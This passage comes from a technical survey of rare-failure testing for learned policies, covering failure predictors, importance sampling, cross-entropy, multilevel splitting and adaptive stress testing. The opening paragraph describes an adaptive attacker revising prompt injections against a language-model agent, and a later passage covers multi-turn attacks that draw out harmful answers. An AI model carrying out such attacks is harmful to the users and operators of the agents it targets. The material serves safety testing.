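An adaptive attacker sometimes finds only modestly more failures than a fixed test set. *EvoSafeHarness* froze a harness and let an attacking model revise each injection after seeing the agent's reaction and the judge's ruling. The original injections succeeded in 10.7% of tasks, and the first two revisions did not raise that share. After sixteen attempts per task, the share with at least one success had risen to 17.9%. The static result was therefore somewhat too optimistic. The experiment used only one kind of attacker with a small budget, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

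These experiments suggest that a policy can score well on fixed tests and still have serious weaknesses. The gap between its score and its actual robustness varies too much between systems to correct with a standard factor, so testers have to measure it for each policy.

### What fixed suites still do well

A fixed suite takes little compute to reuse, because each new checkpoint needs only one run per test, with no search and no adversary to train. The prompt-injection comparison used a 40-case subset because running every adaptive attack on all the static cases would have taken too much compute.

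Repeating the same tests also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old checkpoint fails 50 of 1,000 tests and a new one fails 62. If each had faced a different random sample of tests, the difference of 1.2 percentage points would be about one standard error and could easily be chance. If both had faced the same tests, and the new checkpoint had failed the same 50 plus 12 more, all 12 changes would be in the same direction. If two equally reliable checkpoints differed on 12 tests, that would happen about once in 2,000 comparisons. The advantage is smaller when the outcome of each test is very random, since some results then change by chance in both directions.

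To keep this advantage, the tester has to hold the test conditions constant as well as the inputs. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language-model agents, found that conditions such as the conversation history and session state affect which failures can be reproduced. A saved attack may stop working because someone changed the harness, even if the model is no safer.

Fixed suites are most useful for catching regressions, in which old failures return or old skills disappear. Both happen in practice. The humanoid's reliability rose and fell during training, and the runner that learned to beat one adversarial blocker got worse against a normal opponent. In the two-region example, suppose a later update pushes the failure rate in A back up to 10%. Tests in A, though useless for finding failures in B, then reveal a failure about once in 10 episodes, while random testing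 finds one in A only once in 1,000.

Failing an old test is good evidence that something is wrong with the current policy, but passing every test is evidence only about the inputs the suite covers. This is a reason to keep old tests and run them alongside new ones.

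## Predicting failures from earlier versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues introduced the continuation approach, which uses the failures of weaker versions of a policy to choose tests for the final version. The weaker versions fail often enough to show where failures lie. Replaying a pose that once toppled the humanoid tests only that pose, but a model trained on thousands of recorded falls and successes can also rate poses that no earlier version of the policy faced.

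### From the training log to a failure predictor

Training a classifier to predict failures by running the finished policy on random inputs takes many episodes when failures are rare. A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes needs about 22 million episodes to produce 200 falls, 80 times as many episodes as its training took. An earlier version that falls once in 1,000 episodes produces 200 falls in about 200,000 episodes, and such versions are run during training anyway.

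For every episode, the training program therefore logs the input x, a description θ of the policy at that moment, and the outcome C, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, θ is at most two numbers: the fraction of training steps completed and, when training added random noise to the policy's actions, the amount of noise. Noisier copies of the policy explore more and fall more often, so they supply failures even late in training.

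The tester then fits a model, f̂(x,θ), to the log to estimate the true failure probability f(x,θ). To test a particular checkpoint, the tester enters that checkpoint's training step and sets the noise to zero. Uesato and colleagues left out the start of training, when the policy fails on almost any input, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

The driving predictor was a small neural network. For the humanoid, whose falls were rarer, they used a model that looks up the 32 most similar logged episodes, weights each by its similarity to x, and returns

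(b + total weight of the falls) / (2b + total weight of all 32),

where b is a constant that the model learns. If nothing in the log resembles x, the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction approaches one half. This makes unfamiliar poses look risky, so the tester is likely to try them.

### Why weaker versions can teach the predictor

The approach relies on the same inputs being difficult for early and final versions of the policy, as they are when the failure probability is f(x,θ) = g(x)·h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the input and h is the weakness of the checkpoint. If an early version has 100 times the h of the final one, it fails 100 times as often on every input. Each of its failures is as informative about g as a failure of the final version, so the predictor needs a hundredth as many episodes to learn g.

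The log contains much less information about h for the final version, because that version hardly ever fails. The prediction will probably be too high, since most of the recorded failures come from weaker policies. This does no harm in the factorised case, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor, such as ten, doesn't change the order of the inputs, and the tester picks the same tests. The factor also cancels out of the risk estimate, as the formula for that estimate will show.

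### Searching for a failure

To find a single failure, the tester draws n inputs from the natural distribution, computes f̂ for each and runs the policy only on the input with the highest prediction. If the policy passes, the tester repeats this with n new inputs. Computing a prediction takes far less time than running an episode, so n can be large. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, which confines the tests to roughly the riskiest 0.1% and 0.01% of inputs.

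If the tester knew f exactly, the best strategy would simply be to keep testing x*, the input with the largest failure probability. Whatever the tester has seen so far, the next test fails with probability at most f(x*,θ), so the expected number of tests needed to find a failure is at least 1/f(x*,θ). Repeatedly testing x* achieves this minimum.

This strategy is dangerous with an approximate predictor, because the input with the highest prediction may be one where the prediction is badly wrong. The tester would then repeat a harmless test forever. New draws protect against this, but they also mean testing some inputs that are not the very worst. A larger n relies more on the predictor, which helped in the experiments. Ten times as many draws cut the median number of episodes by a further factor of 1.7 in driving and 2.4 for the humanoid, while a tenth as many made the search four to five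 times slower.

### Estimating the risk

To estimate the overall risk, the tester uses importance sampling, with a test distribution based on the predictor:

1. Draw an input x from the natural distribution and accept it with probability f̂(x,θ)^α, where α is a number the tester chooses. If the input is rejected, draw another.
2. Run the policy on the accepted input. Count a failure as 1/f̂(x,θ)^α and a success as zero.
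3. After T episodes, average the counts and multiply by Z, the mean of f̂^α over a large separate sample of natural inputs.

Only the second step runs the policy. The accepted inputs follow the distribution Q(x) = D(x)·f̂(x,θ)^α/Z, so the importance weight D(x)/Q(x) is Z/f̂(x,θ)^α, which steps 2 and 3 apply. The estimate is right on average as long as f̂ is above zero wherever the policy can fail. If every prediction is too high by a factor c, and none exceeds 1, the estimate stays the same, because the count for each failure is divided by c^α and Z is multiplied by c^α.

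The choice of α affects only how much the estimate varies. Since C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the variance of the estimate from T tests is (M − p²)/T, where

M = Σ Q(x) · (D(x)/Q(x))² · f(x,θ) = Σ D(x)² · f(x,θ)/Q(x).

The tester wants the Q that makes M smallest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ D·√f)² = (Σ √Q · D·√f/√Q)² ≤ (Σ Q) · (Σ D²·f/Q) = M,

because the shares Q sum to 1. The two sides are equal exactly when Q is proportional to D·√f. With an accurate predictor, the best value is therefore α = 1/2.

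Testing each input in proportion to its contribution to the risk, D·f (α = 1), is ideal if every input either always fails or always passes, because every test then fails with the same weight and the variance is zero. When outcomes are random and the predictor is accurate, M equals (Σ D·f^α)·(Σ D·f^(1−α)). If every input has at least a small chance of failure, M is the same at α = 0 and α = 1, so α = 1 is no better than random testing.

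For the late checkpoint in the table of starting poses, for example, random testing needs about 167,000 episodes to estimate the risk with a relative standard error of 10%. Testing with α = 1 needs just as many. About 83% of the tests then start from a backward lean, but a fall from any other pose counts 500 times as much as a fall from a lean. Those other falls occur only once in 10,000 episodes from their poses, and the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. With α = 1/2, only 18% of the tests start from a lean, and 41,000 episodes are enough.

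Real predictors are not accurate, so Uesato and colleagues leave α adjustable. They suggest setting α above 1/2 when the predictor overestimates f and below 1/2 when it underestimates f.

### A failure mode that appears late

The approach assumes that earlier versions failed in ways related to how the final version fails. Suppose a driving policy used to crash on hairpin bends. Late in training it learns to drive faster and starts to leave the road on long, gentle bends that every earlier version took safely. Hairpins and gentle bends each occur on 1% of tracks, and the policy never fails elsewhere.

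| Track | Share of ordinary tracks | Predicted failure probability | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin bend | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Gentle bend | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Other | 98% | 0.01% | 0% |

The true risk is 0.06%, and five-sixths of it comes from gentle bends. With n = 1,000, practically every draw contains a hairpin, so the search tests only hairpins. It finds a crash after about 100 episodes, compared with 1,700 for random testing, and the tester could easily take this for success even though the search never tests the gentle bends that account for most of the risk.

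The estimator runs a few of these tracks because their predicted risk is above zero. With α = 1/2, they make up 0.8% of its tests, which is less than their share of ordinary tracks. In 1,000 tests, there is a 68% chance that none of them ends in a crash, and the estimate is then about 0.01% on average, a sixth of the true risk. If one does end in a crash, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.14%, more than twice the true risk. The method is still unbiased, but with this number of tests it usually underestimates the risk.

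Giving the predictor θ as an input helps only if the log contains enough examples of the new failure. If the policy began to drive faster in the last 5,000 episodes, the log holds two or three crashes on gentle bends. It holds about 150 on hairpins if the earlier versions crashed on 10% of hairpins throughout the 150,000 episodes used for fitting. The humanoid predictor's conservative treatment of unfamiliar inputs doesn't help either, because the log is full of episodes in which the policy took gentle bends safely, so they are familiar inputs.

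Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It protects against a predictor that is worse than random testing, but it can't reveal a new failure mode that is too rare for random tests to find.

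### Results for driving and the humanoid

Uesato and colleagues tested five policies in each of two simulated domains, driving and the humanoid described at the start. In the driving domain, the input is the shape of a race track, given as 12 numbers, and the policy fails if the car hits a wall.

| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
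| First failure, median policy | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| First failure, range over five policies | 200–2,700 | 3–11 | 60,000–180,000 | 19–56 |
| Risk estimate within a factor of three, 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median speedup per policy over random testing was about 200 times in driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. The search also found failures where replaying old ones had not, and it took no more than 56 episodes on average for any policy. So the predictor had learned something about difficult inputs in general, even from the sharper turns of the driving policies' training tracks.

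The humanoid comparison also didn't favour the predictor. For each policy, Uesato and colleagues tested the checkpoint that their estimator had rated most reliable. Choosing the lowest of many estimated failure rates tends to select checkpoints whose failures the predictor misses, which should make those failures harder to find with it.

Fitting the predictor takes time too. In driving, the median search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, but fitting added about 5 minutes, so the overall speedup was 27-fold. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but fitting added 70 minutes, so the overall speedup was 61-fold. (An appendix gives 50 minutes for the fitting, which would make it about 80-fold.) The predictor is fitted once per training run, so the fitting time matters less if the tester wants many failures or has many checkpoints to compare.

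The gains in risk estimation, 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, were smaller than those in search because risk estimation has to cover all the failures, not just the easiest to find. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of the estimates as evidence that their predictor covered all the failures, because a neglected failure mode would make the estimates vary wildly. This accuracy is good evidence that the predictor covered large modes but little evidence that it covered small ones, since an estimate within a factor of three of the truth can still leave out almost two-thirds of the risk.

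Uesato and colleagues also used the estimator to choose among the 50 humanoid checkpoints, 36 of which were indistinguishable under random testing. The guided tests soon produced falls in the weak checkpoints, and the checkpoint chosen with guided tests was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random tests. The researchers confirmed this with separate random tests, so failures that the predictor misses do not explain the difference. The figure is conservative because they counted the two checkpoints that never fell in those separate tests as if each had fallen once.

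### How well do logged failures predict current ones?

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested a failure predictor built in the same way and found similar gains. Its policies learned to brake a simulated car before it hit an obstacle. In one scenario only the car's initial speed varied, and in the other the road also had a patch with different friction. Random testing needed an average of 10,738 episodes to find a crash in the first scenario and 22,252 in the second, while the predictor needed 6 and 36. The first scenario is easy, since a predictor with a single varying input probably has to learn little more than which speeds are too high.

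Vardhan and Sztipanovits report that the predictor's quality varied widely depending on how training went, but give no figures. They attribute the variation to policies that do not improve steadily, which makes earlier failures a poor guide to later ones. Limiting the size of each policy update had little effect.

They therefore added a second model, a mixture of bell curves fitted to the inputs of known failures, so that the tester could draw new tests directly from it. The search alternated between this model and the predictor, and updated the mixture whenever the predictor's tests exposed a new crash. The average then fell to 3 episodes in the first scenario and 5 in the second. The mixture alone needed 3,991 and 4 episodes, respectively, so it is not a reliable replacement.

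*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran logged inputs with the finished policy, which made it clearer how far a training log differs from the final policy's behaviour. The tests used simulations of a car that has to park, a walking humanoid and a small self-driving car called DonkeyCar. The last two columns of the table give approximate values calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Logged outcomes that changed | Logged failures that now pass | Current failures logged as passes |
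|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.0% | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 7.9% | 59% | 57% |
| DonkeyCar | 10.0% | 38% | 44% |

The first column understates the problem because most episodes pass both times. For failures, much of the log is out of date. An earlier version passed more than half of the inputs that now make the humanoid fall. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since the same policy can pass an input on one run and fail it on another, and Xu and colleagues ran each input only once. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how many failures shifted because of training.

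Such logs are still somewhat useful for predicting failures. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained classifiers on the inputs and outcomes of earlier policy versions on the same three tasks. In the parking task, at best 24% of the layouts the classifier labelled as failures were failures, and it caught 17% of all failures. For the humanoid, the figures were 62% and 48%. These tests used held-out episodes from training, so they do not directly measure accuracy on the final policy.

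A predictor with this many errors can still guide a search, because the tester checks every proposed failure by running the policy. Biagiola and Tonella also improved the search by starting from a random input or a recorded failure and changing it step by step to raise the predicted risk, for example by turning the car to face away from its parking space. This found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of generating many random inputs and picking the one with the highest predicted risk. In parking and driving, the log held too few failures to train a classifier (17 and 13), so Biagiola and Tonella trained the model to predict how close each episode came to failure, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the centre of the road.

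Unlike the predictor of Uesato and colleagues, this classifier doesn't receive θ. In the factorised case, that makes no difference to the search. But when failures shift during training, the classifier learns an average over all the versions in the log, and its input contains no sign that hairpins have become safer.

Predictors of this kind also use only the starting conditions and final outcome of each episode. Xu and colleagues trained a world model, a network that predicts what happens next at each step, on the full record of observations and actions. For each new input, the model generates several imagined episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. When they averaged ten such models and ran the 50 inputs each search proposed, they found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar. The best predictor without a world model found 11.2, 17.6 and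 6.8, though the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and DonkeyCar and at most four for the humanoid.

These gains are much smaller than a factor of 3,100, but this humanoid failed on 6.6% of random inputs, so even a perfect predictor could have raised its failure rate only 15-fold. A good predictor helps more when failures are rarer, but there are then fewer failures to train it on.

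Better predictions did not always produce more varied failures. In one DonkeyCar search that started from recorded failures, about 37 of the 50 tests ended in a crash, but 33 of those used roads already logged as failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate world model kept the search close to the known failures, while weaker predictors' errors let it move further away.

The world model also imitates the policy's actions from the training log, so the driver in an imagined episode resembles earlier versions of the policy as well as the final one. Xu and colleagues propose replacing this imitation with the real policy in future work. The imagined car would then drive as fast as the final version does, which might reveal a crash on a gentle bend that no earlier version had.

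### Refitting the predictor as the policy changes

During training, a predictor has to keep up with a policy that changes every few minutes. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, updated theirs with new results from every version. They began with a library of 65,494 dangerous motorway scenarios, which an earlier method had generated by steering one to four cars into the path of another driving model. Each of ten rounds then had three stages:

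1. Run the current policy on 4,096 random scenarios from the library and record which ones end in an accident.
2. Train the predictor on these results and use it to rate the entire library.
3. Draw 128 scenarios with probability proportional to their predicted risk, and train the policy for ten episodes on each.

This adversary is responsive because its selection from a fixed library of scenarios changes during training. To check that the selection followed the policy, Niu and colleagues saved the policy and the predictor from every round and tested all the combinations. Later policies did better on the scenarios that any given predictor selected, and a given policy tended to do worse on those that later predictors selected. The exception was the first-round policy, which did better on some later selections than on earlier ones, so scenarios that are hard for a well-trained policy are evidently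 not always hard for one with less training.

In another check, they made a trained policy less able to detect cars ahead on its left. The share of selected scenarios with a car in that position rose from 17% to 28%. The predictor's only information about the defect came from the accidents it caused.

The predictor had a modest effect on training. Before training, the policy avoided an accident in 62% of the library's scenarios. Ten rounds with the predictor raised this to 79.8%, compared with 75.4% for training on random scenarios and 77.5% for training only on scenarios that the policy had just failed. Results varied by about two percentage points between the five training runs of each method, so the advantage over reusing recent failures is uncertain. The test scenarios came from the same library as the training scenarios.

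Refitting the predictor took little time here, since training the policy took 83% of the six hours and everything else took the remaining hour. New failures were also plentiful, because even the final policy failed on a fifth of the scenarios and every round supplied hundreds of accidents. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, 4,096 random episodes would contain a fall less than 4% of the time, so the predictor would usually have no new failures to learn from. Fresh results therefore solve the problem of outdated labels only while failures are common. Once failures are rare, the tester again depends on older versions or has to concentrate new tests where failures seem likely.

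Another way to keep predictions accurate as the policy changes is to give the predictor more information about the current policy. The training step used by Uesato and colleagues indicates how old a version is but not how it drives. The capability predictor in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) instead takes a description of the current policy's general driving behaviour and its responses within a particular scenario, and returns the probability that the policy will succeed there. This avoids fully simulating every candidate scenario. In the example of the gentle bends, such a predictor's input could at least include the car's higher speed. To predict that this speed makes gentle bends dangerous, the predictor would still need training examples in which fast driving led to crashes in some scenario.

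## Searching the current policy for rare failures

A failure predictor learns from weaker versions of the policy, so it can miss failures that only the current version has. Some methods search the current checkpoint directly, without data from earlier ones. Since this checkpoint rarely fails, they have to learn from the tests it passes, which requires a score for how close each test came to failure. For the humanoid, the score could be the lowest height the head reached. An episode where the head sank to 0.8 metres came closer to the 0.7-metre limit than one where it stayed at 1.3 metres. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* calls such a score robustness.

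### The cross-entropy method

Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe this method as adaptive importance sampling. It moves the test distribution Q towards the failures in a loop:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from Q, which starts out as the natural distribution D, and run the policy on each.
2. If at least 100 of them fail, stop and estimate the risk from this batch by importance sampling.
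3. Otherwise, keep the 100 inputs that came closest to failure.
4. Refit Q to these inputs, weighting each by D(x)/Q(x), and return to step 1.

The weights steer the search towards failures that are likely in ordinary use. The weighted refit gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the natural distribution of the hardest inputs. Minimising this divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy.

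Suppose a robot receives one push per episode. The pushes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot falls if a push exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million episodes. In the first batch, the hardest tenth of the pushes exceed 1.28 and average 1.75, so the second batch is centred on 1.75. If the spread stays the same, the next two refits move the centre to about 3.3 and then 4.8, where about half of the pushes make the robot fall. The four batches take 4,000 tests in total and give an estimate of the fall probability with a relative standard error of about 7%. Random testing would need about 180 million tests to reach the same precision.

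This example is favourable because it has only one kind of failure and a bell curve fits it well. In harder problems, Q can concentrate on a few of the failures and stop sampling the others. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) links instability in cross-entropy updates to this concentration, and prevents it by setting a minimum spread for Q. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) instead combine a narrow distribution with a heavy-tailed one, which keeps producing some extreme inputs.

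### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, treats a one-in-a-million failure as six successive events that each have a probability of one in ten. It doesn't require fitting a distribution.

The tester first runs N natural inputs and finds the score that the hardest tenth of them reach. The tester then copies that tenth and alters each copy slightly to produce N new inputs for the next stage, rejecting any altered copy that no longer reaches the score. A further acceptance rule ensures that the new inputs follow the natural distribution among all inputs that reach the score. The tester repeats the process with the new inputs, using the score that their hardest tenth reach. If a tenth of the inputs in the sixth stage are failures, the estimated risk is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

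If all the inputs were independent, each stage would estimate its probability of 0.1 with a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1·N) = 9/N. The six variances sum to about 54/N, so a relative standard error of 10% requires N = 5,400, or 32,400 tests in total. Random testing needs 100 million tests for the same precision. If the failure were ten times rarer, random testing would need a billion tests, while splitting would need a seventh stage and about 44,000 tests.

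In practice, altered copies resemble the inputs they came from, so each stage needs more tests than this. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 tests per stage, or 100,000 in total, for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million random tests.

Splitting can also miss a failure mode that gives no warning. Suppose half of a robot's falls come from a gradual loss of balance and half from sudden slips, and inputs close to those that cause slips score no worse than ordinary ones. The early stages then keep mostly inputs that disturb the robot's balance and few or none that lead to slips, so the final estimate will usually be about half the true risk.

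Engineers use splitting to test self-driving cars. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said their companies use similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits these techniques.

### Adaptive stress testing

When the input is a long sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements, it can be easier to choose the disturbances one at a time. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to do this. At each step, the adversary observes the situation, chooses a disturbance x and receives the reward log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x occurring naturally. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty, which is usually smaller the closer the policy came to failing. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities,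 so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses this reward in a simulation of a car and a crossing pedestrian. At each step, the pedestrian has a 1% chance of accelerating in each of four directions and a 96% chance of not accelerating. If an episode lasts ten steps, a particular path with two accelerations has a probability of 0.01² × 0.96⁸, or about 1 in 14,000. A path with three is 96 times less likely, so the adversary earns more from a collision that takes only two.

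The risk of a collision, however, is the combined probability of all the paths that lead to one. Two accelerations can occur at 45 different pairs of steps. If every pair led to a collision, the risk from these paths alone would be about 0.3%, or 45 times the probability of the single path. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake the very low probability of one path for evidence of safety. They also note that with enough training, the best paths all become slight variations of a single failure.

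An adversary learns little from uneventful steps, as Liu and Feng noted, so dense reinforcement learning removes these steps from the training data and connects the critical ones. Feng and colleagues introduced the method for vehicle testing in 2023 and reported that the resulting adversarial traffic made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

### From a likely failure to an estimate of the risk

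Lipkis and Agogino extended adaptive stress testing by having the adversary learn a failure policy, which gives the disturbance most likely to lead to failure from any given state. The tester therefore doesn't need a new search for every starting point. Lipkis and Agogino also used this policy for importance sampling. At each step, the tester draws a disturbance from the natural distribution and, with a probability of 95%, adds the disturbance from the failure policy.

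One test of a learned adversary uses a simplified aircraft landing with ten random gusts. The landing fails if the aircraft touches down too far to the left or right. The aircraft doesn't steer, so the exact risk of failure can be calculated, and it is about 4 in 10 trillion. After 25,000 training episodes, the adversary had learned to push the aircraft too far in either direction. Another 10 million episodes gave an estimate 19% below the true risk, with a reported standard error of 42% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 2.5 trillion episodes per failure.

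The true uncertainty is probably much larger than 42%. The adversary controls the gusts, but the aircraft's starting position still comes from the natural distribution. Half of failures begin at least 5.4 standard deviations from the centre line, and only about one landing in 12 million starts that far out. Ten million episodes usually contain at most one such start, so the estimate tends to be too low, and the measured spread does not account for starts that were never sampled. A tester therefore has to apply importance sampling to the starting states as well as the disturbances.

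### Accelerated policy evaluation

Accelerated policy evaluation, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, learns the adversary and the risk estimate together. Let v(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in failure, and let P(s′|s) be the natural probability of moving from s to s′. The ideal adversary moves to s′ with probability

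P(s′|s) · v(s′)/v(s).

Each step then has an importance weight of v(s)/v(s′). Multiplying these weights along an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves v(s₀)/v(s_T), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. Every episode ends in failure, where v = 1, so every episode has the weight v(s₀), which is exactly the risk, and the estimate would have no variance.

The tester doesn't know v, so the program starts with a rough estimate and improves it after every step, using the estimated risk of the next state. It then adjusts the adversary to match the new estimate. A lower limit on the adversary's probabilities keeps the weights from becoming too large.

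In a small grid world where the policy failed 0.4% of the time, this took about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for random testing. In a harder test, a car turned left at a junction at constant speed while the adversary drove another car. Crashes naturally occur 1.7 times in a million, but after about 1,000 episodes the adversary caused one 75% of the time. Random testing would almost certainly have found no crash in 1,000 episodes. Over five runs, the adversary's risk estimates averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude.

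The method did not always give steadier estimates than random testing. In a simulated moon landing that failed about once in 770 episodes, its estimates varied three times as much as those from random testing.

Xu and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method. Its adversary caused crashes even more often in the left-turn test and an easier version of it, but its risk estimates were close to zero. They suspect that it had concentrated on only some of the failure modes. Their implementation may also explain part of the difference, because it divided positions and speeds into a coarse grid. Accelerated policy evaluation overestimated the risk more than a thousandfold in the harder left-turn test when it used the same kind of grid.

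### When a test can only pass or fail

Uesato and colleagues argued that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting would not work well because the failure signal was binary, but they did not compare either method with their failure predictor.

The argument is correct for the basic versions of the cross-entropy method and splitting. Almost all batches of 1,000 humanoid episodes contain no fall. If episodes are scored only as pass or fail, all 1,000 inputs in such a batch are tied, and the cross-entropy method cannot pick the hardest 100. Splitting has no intermediate scores to use as stages, so it becomes random testing.

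The tester could have scored the humanoid by the lowest height its head reached, instead of using a binary signal. It is unclear whether this would have helped, because a controlled crouch also lowers the head and may be safe.

Some methods can also work without a score. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) removed the distance between car and pedestrian from the adversary's reward. Its search stores partial sequences of disturbances, replays a promising one and explores from where it ends. The search found collisions in scenarios where a tree search and an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found none. A search can therefore succeed with a binary signal, but this method does not estimate risk.

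Accelerated policy evaluation does estimate the risk from a binary signal, because v(s) acts as a learned score. It still needs examples of failure to learn that score. In the harder left-turn test, Xu and colleagues therefore started with an adversary whose driving varied more than ordinary traffic. Like the weaker policies in the previous section, this adversary made failures common enough to learn from. A tester could do the same for the humanoid by starting it from a wider range of poses.

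Language models have no obvious physical measure of how close an answer came to being harmful. Wang and colleagues built a score from the internal activations of a language model that judges safety, and used it for multilevel splitting. They tested it on attacks in which another model revised its requests over up to 20 turns. The estimated rates of harmful answers differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

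This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The harmful answers counted as rare only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000. The method also needs a correction factor calculated from labelled answers. When Wang and colleagues reused a factor from one class of attack on another, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the factor reduced the error to 2.9%, so a new checkpoint might well require new labels too.

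### Starting from the previous search

Searching from scratch on every checkpoint repeats a lot of work. A warm start reduces the number of tests by starting from the previous checkpoint's adversary or test distribution, but it can keep the search in a region where training has already fixed most of the failures.

Suppose further training strengthens the robot in the example above against forward pushes, so that it falls only if one exceeds 6, but also makes it fall when a backward push exceeds 5. A search warm-started with the old distribution, centred on 4.8, will practically never try a strong backward push. It still finds a fall in about 12% of tests, so it seems to work well, but forward falls now account for only 0.3% of the risk. Its risk estimate settles at about one in a billion, nearly 300 times too low.

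Corso and Kochenderfer tested warm starts on ten saved versions of a policy learning to reach a goal in a grid world while avoiding an adversary, and on ten versions of a car whose blind spot shrank from one version to the next. Reusing the previous adversary gave a clear head start in both cases, but the advantage got smaller as the policy improved. With further training, the reused adversary did as well as a newly trained one in the driving test but not in the grid world.

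The driving test favoured reuse because the blind spot always pointed in the same direction and the old failures only became rarer. Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer of the reused network, so the poor result in the grid world may come from this restriction rather than from the warm start itself.

Combining all the earlier adversaries with a new one that learned from scratch worked better. A small network was trained to weight each adversary according to the situation. The combined adversary usually became more effective than one trained only from scratch. To match that adversary, it needed up to 50% fewer training steps in the grid world and less than a tenth as many in some of the driving tests.

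### Mixing old and new test distributions

The same approach works for importance sampling. The tester gives part of the tests to the natural distribution, part to distributions from earlier searches and part to a fresh search on the current checkpoint. For each episode, the tester picks one of these distributions at random and uses it for the whole episode. The importance weight is still D(x)/Q(x), where Q is the full mixture:

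Q(x) = a₁Q₁(x) + a₂Q₂(x) + … , with shares a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1.

The variance of the risk estimate depends on M = Σ D(x)²·f(x,θ)/Q(x), as in the previous section. Since Q is never smaller than aᵢQᵢ, M is at most 1/aᵢ times its value with Qᵢ alone. If the natural distribution gets a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the tester needs at most about ten times as many tests as with random testing. If a good fresh distribution gets 45%, M is at most about 2.2 times its value with that distribution alone.

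Choosing one distribution for the whole episode is important for this guarantee. Lipkis and Agogino chose again at every step, with a 5% chance of a natural disturbance. Over ten steps, that raises the limit on the weight from 20 to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

The table shows the rule applied to the retrained robot, assuming that a new search has found the backward falls and centred its distribution on −5.2.

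| Test distribution | Tests for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|
| Random | 350 million |
| Old search only | No practical number |
| 10% random, 90% old search | 3.5 billion |
| 10% random, 45% old search, 45% fresh search | 1,400 |

Adding random tests to the old search limits the weights, but the estimate is still not useful with a realistic number of tests. Of 10,000 tests, only about 1,000 would be random, and they would almost certainly include no backward falls. The improvement comes from the new search, which requires a few thousand additional tests.

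If the tester dropped the old distribution and gave its share of the tests to the fresh one, about 640 tests would be enough to measure the risk of backward falls this accurately. But only the random tests could then find forward falls, and a single forward fall would make the estimate badly wrong. Measuring the whole risk with a relative standard error of 10% would therefore take about 12 million tests. Keeping the old distribution takes fewer than 800 extra tests, and it would let the tester quickly notice if later training brought the forward falls back.

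## Attacking, patching and attacking again

Engineers need to search for failures again each time they repair a policy, and the simplest way to do this is in a loop. They freeze the policy and train an adversary against it, then freeze the adversary and train the policy to resist it, and then train another adversary against the retrained policy.

Freezing the policy under attack, called the victim, makes the adversary easier to train. In a two-player game, what happens after a move depends on both players, but a victim that never changes is effectively part of the adversary's environment, so standard reinforcement learning can train the adversary. If both sides learn at once, as in the methods of the next section, each faces an opponent that keeps changing.

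### One repair of the humanoid runner

Gleave and colleagues attacked a humanoid runner, retrained it and attacked it again. The runner learned to resist a blocker that lay on the ground, but then lost to a new one that tripped it. The first blocker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games.

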